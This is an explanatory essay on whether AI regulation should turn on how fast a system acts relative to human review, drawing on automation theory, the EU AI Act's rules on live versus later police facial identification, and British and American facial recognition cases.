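# Should AI rules depend on how fast a system acts relative to human review?

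## Action speed, review time and the kinds of human review

Some laws and technical rules treat an automated system differently when it acts faster than a person can check it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts tighter conditions on police who match faces live than on police who search recorded footage later. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices fall past a set limit. Lawyers and engineers now propose similar rules for AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

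Rules of this kind compare a system's action speed with human review time. Action speed is how soon a system acts after it receives its input, and how many actions it takes in a given time. Review time is how long a person needs to understand one action and decide whether to allow, stop or undo it. The argument for these rules is that people lose control when a system acts faster than they can review its actions, and that the law should respond. It is less clear how well this comparison indicates risk, partly because "speed" covers several different quantities and partly because slow systems also do a good deal of harm.

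The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is complete. His simplest example was a car, which may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and braked. Wiener argued that anyone who starts a machine they may be unable to stop in time had better be quite sure that the purpose built into it is the one they really want, but he did not call for slower machines.

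Wiener thought that people in charge of a fast machine often lack the knowledge they need to control it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. The machine's operators may likewise have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

The same article also gives an example slow enough for a person to follow. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, having learned too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener adds that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

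### Four quantities inside "speed"

The delay before a single action is the time between a system's input and its response. For an airbag this is a few hundredths of a second, so no one could approve its deployment in time.

The number of actions a system takes per hour is separate from how quickly it reacts. An airbag reacts almost instantly but fires at most once in the life of a car. A program that works through a benefits register overnight may send ten thousand letters by morning, even if its data is months old.

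The time until harm occurs also matters. Wiener's driver has no time to correct a mistake, but a mistaken letter demanding money causes no harm until somebody opens it, and perhaps little until that person pays. That can leave weeks for a complaint to work, even if software produced the letter in a millisecond.

The last period to consider is the time in which someone can still undo the harm. An administrator can restore a deleted file for as long as the backup exists. Once a recipient has read an email, the sender cannot undo the disclosure. Police can release a wrongly arrested person within hours, but they cannot restore the time that person spent in custody.

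A legal test that measures one of these quantities can miss the other three. Control depends on reviewability, the practical possibility that a person can examine an action and still change its result. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a reviewer needs adequate evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the result, and that approval becomes largely formal without these. Speed directly affects the time available but only indirectly affects the other conditions. A clerk who has a week to look at a decision but no power to reverse it still lacks reviewability.

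How fast AI technology itself develops, and whether safeguards keep up with it, is a different question.

### Before, during or after the action

A person can review an automated action before, during or after it happens. Under prior approval, a person must agree to the action before the system takes it. Under supervised operation, the system acts without prior approval while a person watches and can intervene. In after-the-fact review, a person examines actions the system has already taken.

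Military writers have a parallel vocabulary. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) calls a human "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for approval after each task, "on the loop" if it continues unless someone halts it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can step in while it runs. The category depends on how people can oversee the machine, so it can change while the machine stays the same. The owner of a household thermostat is out of the loop while away from home. With a phone app that shows the temperature and changes the setting, the owner is on the loop whenever they look, even though the thermostat is the same and runs at the same speed.

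Speed undermines human control most in supervised operation. Scharre thinks that giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in dense traffic at highway speed creates "the illusion of control", but that the same wheel may make a slow car safer if the person behind it is attentive. Prior approval works only if the person has enough information to judge, and even then they may not recognise a failure until it has happened once. But the machine then stops and waits, so a person who has seen the failure can refuse the next action.

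In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew finer distinctions. They were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and they set out ten levels of automation that other fields later borrowed. At the lowest level, the person makes all the decisions and the computer only carries them out. In the next few levels, the computer offers options, then recommends one. At level five, it carries out its chosen action only if the person approves. At level six, it informs the person and goes ahead unless the person stops it within the time available. From level seven upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it has to report what it did. At level ten, it decides everything, including whether to tell anyone.

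Two level-six systems with the same button on the screen can give people very different amounts of control, depending on how long they have to object. An hour is close to prior approval, while half a second in effect leaves only after-the-fact review.

The scale runs along a single line from human control to computer control, which implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman (2020) instead treats them as independent dimensions and argues that designers should seek both high automation and high human control. This matters for any rule about speed, because people may remain firmly in charge of a very fast machine if they have fixed beforehand what it may do. Setting those limits in advance is close to Wiener's advice to settle the purpose first.

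Whether people should review an AI agent's actions before, during or after they happen is disputed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends a mixture of approval checkpoints, monitoring during operation and review in batches, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Review after the fact is the least demanding of these, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that it is inadequate, because people who see only an agent's finished output miss errors made on the way, and because nobody can list in advance every sequence of steps a flexible agent might take. The paper concludes that people must assess an agent while it runs. This is persuasive for an agent with access to a bank account, but less so for one drafting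 a memo that a person will read before anyone acts on it, although that reader could still miss hidden errors.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is not enough if they leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples of irreversible actions include emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and new code on live systems. The paper also describes how an agent can keep working while one of its actions awaits approval. The controlling software traces which planned steps depend on that action and holds only those. An agent organising a conference would wait for permission to pay the deposit on a hall, and would put off printing the address on the invitations, but could carry on compiling the guest list. Once the person decides, the software checks the held steps again against current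 conditions before it runs them.

### Processes that cannot wait

The time available for review also depends on what surrounds the system. The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, used the term tight coupling for processes that cannot wait. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's 1984 book on a US health agency's website, says that such a process, once begun, must finish within a certain period. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, adds other signs, including a fixed order of steps, a single method of reaching the goal, and little slack in supplies or staff. A dam is tightly coupled because the failure of one part causes others to fail. In a loosely coupled system such as a university, another teacher can stand in for an absent one, and the institution can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

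Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous of them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this is too pessimistic, because engineers can deliberately loosen the coupling. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps ample distance between aircraft, so that a controller can correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. The spacing gives controllers time for review without requiring aircraft to fly slower.

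### How much harm before the system stops

A rough formula brings these pieces together:

**harmful exposure = action rate × exposure window × average harm per action × share that cannot be undone**

The exposure window is the time from the first harmful action until the system stops. It includes the time people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and find a control that works. Scharre's earlier concept of "damage potential" is closely related. It depends on how hazardous the task is, how long people take to correct a failure and how fast the weapon engages targets, as well as on its ammunition and geographic reach. The formula adds reversibility, which matters more for most office software than for missiles.

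Consider two malfunctioning agents, each of which gets every action wrong.

| | Fast agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | 20 a minute | 1 a minute |
| Exposure window | 16 minutes | 1 week |
| Actions before it stops | 320 | 10,080 |
| What one reviewer can check, at 30 seconds per action | 2 of every 20 | every action |

The slow agent takes 31.5 times as many harmful actions as the fast one. If each action does $10 of damage and people can reverse half of it, the fast agent causes $1,600 of lasting damage and the slow one $50,400. If somebody had noticed the slow agent after five hours and twenty minutes, it would have taken 320 actions, the same number as the fast one.

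The result can easily reverse. If the fast agent deletes customer records that have no backup, and the slow one misfiles invoices that a clerk can correct, the fast agent is worse once its lasting harm per action exceeds 31.5 times the slow agent's. A legal test based only on action rate leaves out the other three factors.

The last row of the table shows how speed affects review. A person who needs 30 seconds per action can check two a minute, so 18 of the fast agent's 20 go unchecked. Checking them all would take ten people working without a pause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than their overseers can examine. It warns that this can happen long before any visible failure, as tired reviewers begin to approve by reflex.

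Still, a reviewer can stop a broken system without checking every action. If every action is wrong, the reviewer will discover the problem on the first check, after 30 seconds and about ten actions. Rare errors take longer to find. Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful and the reviewer picks actions at random. On average, the reviewer will need 100 checks, or 50 minutes, to find a harmful one. By then the agent will have taken 1,000 actions, about ten of them harmful, and whether that is tolerable depends on what those ten were.

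One person can keep pace with the slow agent, with half of every minute to spare, but checking a full week of its work would take 84 hours, more than two full-time jobs. Few organisations would pay for that. The agent in the example ran for a week because nobody checked its work, and a law that applied only to systems faster than human review would not have covered it.

The multiplication assumes that every action adds the same amount of harm, but in a tightly coupled system one error may set off others. It also uses a fixed irreversible share, although that share often grows as the days pass and backups expire. And it covers only one system at a time. Scharre points out that identical systems probably have identical flaws, so the relevant total is the damage that all the copies in use could do together. For some actions, such as launching a missile at the wrong aircraft, even one is too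 many, so the rate hardly matters.

Even so, the formula helps to sort the remedies. A kill switch, which is any way of stopping a system immediately, shortens the exposure window. A rollback, which returns a database or program to an earlier state, lowers the share that is beyond repair. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that neither is certain to work on AI agents, particularly when the actions are irreversible. A cap on actions per minute lowers the rate, and prior approval can prevent a harmful action if the reviewer recognises it as harmful.

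### Three uses of speed in law

Legal rules use speed for three purposes, which policy debates tend to confuse. Speed can trigger stricter duties, as when the AI Act treats live face matching more severely than later searches. Rules can also set time limits on machines or people. A circuit breaker stops trading machines for a set period, while a deadline may limit how long an official has to review a decision or a citizen has to contest one. Finally, speed can justify waiving prior approval. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile may have no time to authorise each shot, so the rules let the weapon fire under supervision.

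The fact that a machine acts faster than a person can be a trigger for regulation or an excuse for skipping human review, depending on the harm that waiting would cause. If a ship's weapon waits for permission, the incoming missile may hit. If the police wait before acting on a face match, they may lose a suspect, or they may avoid stopping the wrong person. A legislator who writes "faster than human review" into a statute therefore still has to say what happens when the system pauses, and who bears the loss if it doesn't pause.

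## Live and later facial identification under the EU AI Act

Whether a police face search is legal under the AI Act depends on when the police run it. With three exceptions, the Act bans the police from using software to compare the faces of passers-by with a police database while those people are still near the camera. The Act permits the police, under conditions, to run the same comparison on a recording the next morning, even with the same camera, database and software.

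### What makes identification live

The Act regulates "remote biometric identification" systems, which Article 3(41) defines as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Biometric data are machine-readable measurements of the body or behaviour, so the rules cover voices and ways of walking as well as faces. They do not cover a passport gate, because it only checks whether the traveller matches the photograph in the passport. They also do not cover a metro barrier that passengers deliberately approach to have their faces scanned, because those passengers are actively involved. People are not actively involved just because a sign warns them about cameras.

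Article 3(42) covers live identification, which the Act calls "real-time", where capture, comparison and identification all happen without a significant delay. The Act's preamble (reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 17* page) adds that nobody may get around the live rules by building in minor delays. Later identification, which the Act calls "post", uses material that already exists, such as security camera footage or pictures from a private phone, and makes the comparison only after a significant delay. The Act doesn't define a significant delay in seconds or hours.

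### The ban and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of live remote identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only when every part of this description is met, so speed alone never triggers it. A supermarket that scans customers on its own behalf to find known shoplifters is outside the ban, even if its system is as fast as a police system, though data protection law may still forbid the practice. Border control points and prisons are also outside the ban because they do not count as publicly accessible, but a stadium does count, even though spectators need a ticket.

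The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, released in February 2025, give the most detailed official reading of the ban. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

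The three exceptions allow live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or finding missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a person suspected of one of the 16 kinds of serious crime in the Act's Annex II, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

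The exceptions allow police to search only for particular people, even when the crime is serious. In one of the European Commission's examples, police at a city festival compare everyone at the entrances with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. The Commission considers this unlawful because the police are scanning the crowd in the hope of finding someone on the list. They might act lawfully if they had a photograph of one trafficker, a European Arrest Warrant for him and reason to believe he would be at the festival. Police may not use live matching to catch a shoplifter, even with a good photograph, because shoplifting is not listed in Annex II.

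Police may use live identification only if their member state has passed a law setting out which exceptions it allows and for which crimes. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to differ between countries as a result.

Even with a national law in place, the police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system before they use it, though in urgent cases they can register it afterwards. They must also limit the search to a defined area and period. The Act requires authorisation for each use of cameras for live facial identification, but not for installing cameras capable of face matching.

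### Two authorisation procedures

Article 26(10) governs police use of later identification, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives its full text. Its rules resemble those for live identification but restrict the police considerably less.

| | Live identification | Later identification |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | The three exceptions, if national law adopts them | Any purpose linked to a criminal offence, criminal proceeding, threat of an offence or specific missing person |
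| Who authorises | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| Starting before authorisation | Only in justified urgency | Allowed without proof of urgency |
| Latest time to ask | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Exemption from authorisation | None | First identification of a potential suspect |
| After a refusal | Stop at once, delete all data and results | Stop at once, delete the personal data linked to the search |
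| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The police must ask for permission within the 24-hour or 48-hour limit, but the Act sets no deadline for the answer. The European Commission counts the 24 hours from when officers switch the cameras on and the system makes its first comparison. In an emergency, police could therefore run live matching through a five-hour event and send their request the next morning, provided they show that getting permission first was "effectively and objectively impossible". If the judge then refuses, the police have to delete the data, but this does not undo any stop and search they have already carried out.

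The 48-hour rule for later searches does not require urgency. Police may routinely search first and request authorisation within two days, even when the footage is six months old and nothing would be lost by waiting. This is hard to explain if the distinction between live and later identification is meant to make use of the extra time that later identification provides.

The exemption for a first identification may matter more than either deadline. It applies when police use the system to identify a potential suspect on the basis of objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Suppose a shop's camera records a burglar's face and a detective compares the picture with a database of earlier arrests. The detective needs no authorisation, because the burglar has not yet been identified. If the detective finds a match and then wants to search a month of station footage for that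 person, this is a targeted search for a suspect and needs authorisation.

There is a practical case for this exemption, since police may have to identify unknown faces in many routine investigations and getting a court order for each would be slow. But this is also the point at which an innocent person who resembles the burglar enters the investigation. The authorisation procedure mainly protects people from being followed through recordings and does little to prevent mistaken identification.

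The Act relies on another rule for that, which applies to both live and later identification. The police may not rely solely on the system's output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. The European Commission gives the example of arresting and imprisoning someone on the basis of a face match alone, and suggests checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time. The rule requires further evidence but does not specify how much.

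### Why the Act treats live matching more severely

Recital 32 gives the Act's reasons for restricting live identification. One is that it may affect the private life of a large part of the population and make people feel under constant surveillance, which may discourage them from joining assemblies. Another is that technical errors can produce biased results, particularly regarding age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. The recital also cites "the immediacy of the impact and the limited opportunities for further checks or corrections".

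Only this last reason depends on speed. If a face-matching program makes more mistakes with older people, it will also make them on recordings. A protester who expects the police to go through the footage afterwards may be just as likely to stay at home as one who expects them to watch live.

The argument from speed is still serious. Suppose a live system alerts an officer at a station. The officer has perhaps a minute to compare two pictures before the person boards a train, and a wrong decision means an innocent person is stopped, possibly in front of colleagues or children. A detective with the same match from a recording can look for other photographs, ask about an alibi or check whether the suspect was abroad. Later identification therefore gives more review time and a longer interval before any harm occurs.

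But more time doesn't guarantee better checking. The detective may trust the match and spend the week building a case around it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, has advised police forces to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the European Commission, the Board lists time pressure among the causes, along with burdensome procedures and fear for one's career. A slower search removes the time pressure but not the burdensome procedures or the fear.

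Some mistakes also come to light sooner in live use, although the police have less time to check a match before they act. A person wrongly stopped at a station can often prove who they are within minutes. Someone wrongly identified from a recording might not find out until the police come to the door, when it may be hard to remember where they were at the time it was made.

### How long is a significant delay?

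The Act does not specify how long a delay must be to count as significant, so the European Commission proposes treating a delay as significant "at least" when the person has probably left the place where the system captured their data. In the Commission's example, a system that screens visitors as they arrive at a concert is live. If an incident occurs during the concert and police run the software on the recordings afterwards to find the offender, that is later identification.

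Testing whether the person has left is better than setting a fixed number of minutes because it follows the reason for the ban. Officers can act on a match immediately while the person is still there, but once the person has left, officers usually have to look for them, which leaves an opportunity to check the match. The words "at least" mean that a delay is significant if the person has left, but a court could also find a delay significant when the person is still there.

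Suppose a camera films people entering a railway station, and the software produces a match 30 seconds later. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, the person has gone about 42 metres and is probably still in the station. This is live identification, and the rule against minor delays supports that classification.

The example also shows that "the place" cannot mean the area the camera covers. A pedestrian may cross that area in five seconds. If identification counted as later once the person had left it, almost all identification by street cameras would qualify, and the ban would hardly apply to anything. The place must be larger, such as the station or a stretch of street, though the guidelines do not say how large.

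If the match comes after 20 minutes in the same station, most commuters will have caught a train or walked away, and someone who kept walking could be 1.7 kilometres away. The delay is probably significant, so the ban would not apply. At a football stadium, a spectator filmed at the turnstile is likely to be in a seat 20 minutes later, so identification by the same system with the same delay is probably live.

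A march is harder to classify. Twenty minutes after passing a camera, a demonstrator may be several streets away but still in the march, with police on both sides. The European Commission describes live systems as tools for reacting quickly and following people's movements. On that description the search looks live, because officers further along the route could act on it at once. A police force that deliberately held its matches for 20 minutes would also have to explain why this wasn't the kind of delay that recital 17 rules out. A court could reasonably decide either way.

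Suppose police search footage of an afternoon protest march that night, after the participants have gone home. This is later identification, as in the concert example, so the ban on live identification does not apply. The answer might change if the protest were an encampment whose members were still asleep in the square, even though the same number of hours had passed.

If the protest footage shows someone throwing a bottle at an officer, Article 26(10) allows the police to run that person's face through a database without authorisation, as a first identification. If they want to search the rest of the footage for a suspect they have already identified, they need authorisation before the search or within 48 hours of it. They may not identify everyone in the square just to learn who attended, because the article forbids untargeted use without any link to an offence.

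The European Commission also discusses an officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and submits the picture for an immediate search. This may fall under the live ban, depending on the circumstances. Whether a search counts as live or later identification therefore depends on how soon the comparison follows, even when the image is a still photograph.

### Are later searches less intrusive?

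The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, criticised the Act's distinction between live and later identification in their Joint Opinion 5/2021 on the first draft. They wrote that the intrusiveness of identification does not always depend on whether it happens live, and gave the example of a political protest, where identifying participants afterwards is likely to deter people from taking part. They called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces.

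EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, campaigned for a ban on both live and later identification. The Brussels branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another rights group, followed EDRi in challenging the draft's definition of remote identification, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. It also objected to the number of exemptions from the ban. After the Act passed, Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), subtitled "Much ado about nothing?", discussed the distinction between live and later systems.

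The objection is mainly that recordings accumulate. Live matching on one camera for four hours covers four hours of one place. A search through 30 days of footage from 200 cameras covers 144,000 camera-hours, or 36,000 times as much. Live matching can show that a person is at the station now, while a search of recordings can show where that person sleeps, which doctor they visit and whom they meet every week.

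Recordings also allow the police to choose their target afterwards, whereas a live system needs a watchlist drawn up in advance. With stored footage, the police can search in June for someone who interested nobody in March and reconstruct that person's movements in between, which the person cannot prevent by being careful once under suspicion.

The Act partly reflects this objection. *Recital 95*, another paragraph of the preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes later identification as "intrusive". It says police should target it at particular individuals, places and periods, and should use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. These limits would answer much of the objection, but a recital only guides interpretation. Article 26(10) itself requires each use to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and leaves courts or national laws to decide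 whether a month of footage from 200 cameras meets that standard.

One reply from defenders of the distinction is that live matching lets the police stop or arrest a person on the spot, and do so to many people in a short time. A later search of recordings may reveal more, but the police must still find the person before using force against them.

The second reply is that a line based on time is easy to enforce. A judge can compare when a camera captured a face with when the software searched for it, whereas the two sides would argue at length in every case about how intrusive a search was. This reply has some merit, especially for officers who need to know beforehand what they may do. But the Commission's test depends on where a person probably was, and the march shows how uncertain that can be. A fixed limit of, say, 24 hours would be clearer, although police could wait for it to expire.

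Neither reply justifies weak rules for later searches. The possibility of an immediate stop is a good reason for extra restrictions on live matching, but it doesn't determine how much stored footage the police should be able to search without permission. A legislator could keep the ban and also require prior authorisation for any later search covering more than a certain number of cameras or days. That rule would depend on the amount of data searched, which the delay between capture and search does not measure.

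### The 2026 postponement

Article 26(10), which sets duties for later identification, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The regulation delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Those systems include remote biometric identification, and Article 26 is in Section 3. The live ban remains in place, with effect from 2 February 2025.

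Many police forces may have even longer to comply. The European Union gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems already on the market or in service before December 2027, unless the design changes significantly in the meantime. The grace period applies to the type and model of a system, so it can also cover a new unit of an old model. A force that buys such a unit in 2028 might therefore not have to follow Article 26(10) for another two years.

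The official reasons for the delay are late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities. These reasons make sense for manufacturers, who need standards to design and test their products, but they explain much less about why a detective should not have to ask a judge before searching stored footage. The authorisation duty seems to have been delayed because it is in the same part of the Act as the technical duties.

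The postponement also affects live identification indirectly, because Section 2 contains both the general duty to keep automatic logs and the requirement that two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement for judicial authorisation and the ban on decisions based solely on a match already apply to live systems because they are in Article 5.

Other laws still restrict later searches in the meantime. The EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement allows police to process biometric data to identify a person only where this is strictly necessary and national law authorises it, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. National laws may also require police to get permission. But until the end of 2027, the AI Act treats live and later identification even more differently than its text suggests, because its ban on live identification is in force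 while its authorisation duty for later identification is not.

### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

The difference became politically important in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament changed the law on assemblies to prohibit events that breach the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, a change widely seen as aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Taking part in a prohibited event became a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the police gained the power to identify participants through facial recognition. The march went ahead on 28 June with a very large crowd, and the police later announced that they would not pursue people who attended.

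Rights groups, including EDRi and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, argued that the law violated the AI Act because the Hungarian system could return matches quickly enough to count as live. If so, the police could not use it against marchers, because attending a banned assembly is not an offence listed in Annex II, carries no four-year prison sentence and fits neither of the other exceptions. The opposing argument is that officers who submit still images to a central database after an event are carrying out later identification, which the ban does not cover.

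Under the Commission's test, whether the ban applies depends on how the police use the system. Searching photographs from the route while the march was still under way could well fall under the ban, like the secret phone picture, but searching them the following week would not. At the time of the march, the original starting date of Article 26(10) was still more than a year away, so the Act did not yet require authorisation for that later search.

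Article 26(10) might not have protected the marchers anyway. If a petty offence does not count as a "criminal offence" under the Act, a search for people who merely attended has no link to a crime, and the rule against untargeted use should forbid it. If it does count, attendance is itself the offence, and everyone in the footage is a potential suspect. The police could then claim the exemption for first identifications and identify everyone in the crowd without asking a judge.

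How petty offences are classified could also affect the ban on live facial identification, which covers only law enforcement. A government might argue that these offences fall outside criminal law and therefore outside the ban. That argument looks weak because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes protecting public security, and the European Commission counts coercive police measures at demonstrations as crime prevention.

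The speed of the match mattered very little to someone deciding whether to join the march. A fine costs the same whether it is imposed in the street or arrives three weeks later, and an employer or relative who learns of it will not care when the software made the match.

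## What police use of facial recognition shows about live and later searches

The EU's ban on live identification does not bind British police, who match faces live in public places and also search recorded images on a large scale. Their figures, and known mistakes in Britain and the United States, help test whether the extra time in a later search leads to better checks.

### The human check in each use

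In December 2025 Britain's Home Office asked the public how the law should regulate police use of facial recognition. Its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes three uses, and a person has a different role in each.

In live use, the software raises an alert when a passer-by's similarity to someone on the watchlist passes a set score, and an officer has only until the person walks out of reach to decide whether to approach. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how specially trained officers at London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) compare the two images, consider what might have misled the software, and judge whether the match is plausible.

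Under the Met's policy, officers must not stop someone automatically after an alert, although they are generally expected to speak to the person. An alert alone is not enough for an arrest, search or detention, so officers should make further enquiries first. If the person won't cooperate, an officer may arrest them on an honest belief and do the checks afterwards. In practice, officers do much of the checking in the street by talking to the person.

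The Home Office calls later identification "retrospective". The software compares a face from a recording with custody images, the photographs that police take of people they arrest. A trained operator then compares the possible matches with the original picture. The operator can take as long as the case allows and ask a colleague for a second opinion.

In the third use, called "operator-initiated", an officer on the street photographs someone with a phone app, which searches the custody images. The officer then compares the result with the person in front of them. Only two forces were using the app at the time of the consultation. Like a live camera, the app gives an answer on the spot, but it checks one person whom the officer has chosen. The officer can also ask for the person's name.

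### Faces, alerts and arrests

British police and courts have released much more about live use than about later searches.

| Use and period | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Met, live, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | One false alert per 33,435 faces; 2.1% of alerts false | Holgate and Farbey |
| Met, live, 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 453 alerts, none false | Holgate and Farbey |
| Met, live, 11 September 2024 to 10 May 2025 | 1,707,194 people scanned in 130 deployments | Holgate and Farbey |
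| Met, live, 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 12 false alerts, 4 of which led to no contact with the person | Holgate and Farbey |
| Met, live, September 2024 to September 2025 | 962 arrests | Home Office |
| National database, later searches, 2025 | Over 25,000 searches a month | Home Office |

In the 2025 period, eight false alerts led to some contact between police and the wrong person. If the Met's 962 arrests were spread evenly over the year, there was roughly one mistaken contact for every 90 arrests. Nobody can calculate the same ratio for later searches, which are more common than live ones. The Home Office reports 127 arrests from later searches after the riots of summer 2024, but no national count of wrong matches.

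Live facial recognition compares faces far faster than officers could. At a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush in November 2024, an average of 97 faces a minute passed the camera, too many for an officer to check each one against a list of thousands. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's statistician found that the average watchlist held 15,537 entries and that positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the list, or about nine per deployment. An average deployment scanned about 13,000 people, so the software makes some 200 million comparisons and leaves officers with around nine people to consider. Officers have little time to do this because the person is walking away, and slower software would not give them more time.

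Longer watchlists produce many more false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software at the similarity threshold then in use. It wrongly matched about one face in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. The Met has since raised the threshold, which reduces false alerts. Later searches run against millions of custody images. If the error rate kept rising in proportion to the size of the list, a search of ten million images would produce a false match about one time in six. This is only an illustration, because the national database uses different software, but it suggests why a later search needs a careful operator even when there is no time pressure.

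The software for later searches also had a documented bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained that it had only just learned of "historical bias" in the algorithm that forces across the country use on the national database. But the laboratory's tests of the Met's live software found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, according to the Met's evidence in court. The ICO also audited five forces, which complied with data protection rules better in live use than in later searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This may be partly because campaigners and courts have paid more attention to live cameras.

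Live deployments also differ greatly in their results. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that a Met pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests from more than 470,000 people who passed, or one arrest per 2,700. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial by London's rail police that scanned over 500,000 faces, cost £320,000, and produced one false match and no arrests. Both systems worked live and on similar numbers of people, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the watchlist or the location.

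A correct match does not always justify a stop either. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The software presumably identified the other 79 correctly, so they do not appear in any count of false alerts. Whether police should have stopped them depends on who should be on the watchlist, and more time to compare faces would not have settled that.

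### A wrongful stop in London

On 23 February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence. A live camera had matched him with his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaching bail and accused of seriously injuring Thompson. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They stopped questioning him after checking his brother's police record and seeing a passport photograph on Thompson's phone.

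This was a poor use of review time, but the time was short and the mistake was discovered on the spot. The officers had doubts, and they might have ended the matter sooner if they had been expected to let the person go when in doubt.

Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The police settled the part of the claim about the stop and paid him an undisclosed sum. The rest of the case concerned a new policy the Met adopted in September 2024. On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed this part, finding that the policy limits clearly enough why, where and against whom officers may use live cameras.

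The ruling is narrow. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and that the court was not judging the merits of the technology. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026), the legal academic Page says this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The court therefore did not decide whether the police had treated Thompson lawfully, or whether scanning thousands of people to find a few is worth it.

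### Wrongful arrests after later searches

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The following March the Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the recording. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020, about ten months after the search, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. His lawyer said nobody had asked Williams before the arrest where he was on the day of the theft.

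Other Americans have had similar experiences. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 over a theft at a hotel about 30 miles from where he had been. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and held him for six days. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking that happened more than two weeks earlier. Each arrest followed a search of recorded or stored images, and in each case investigators had at least several days to check the result.

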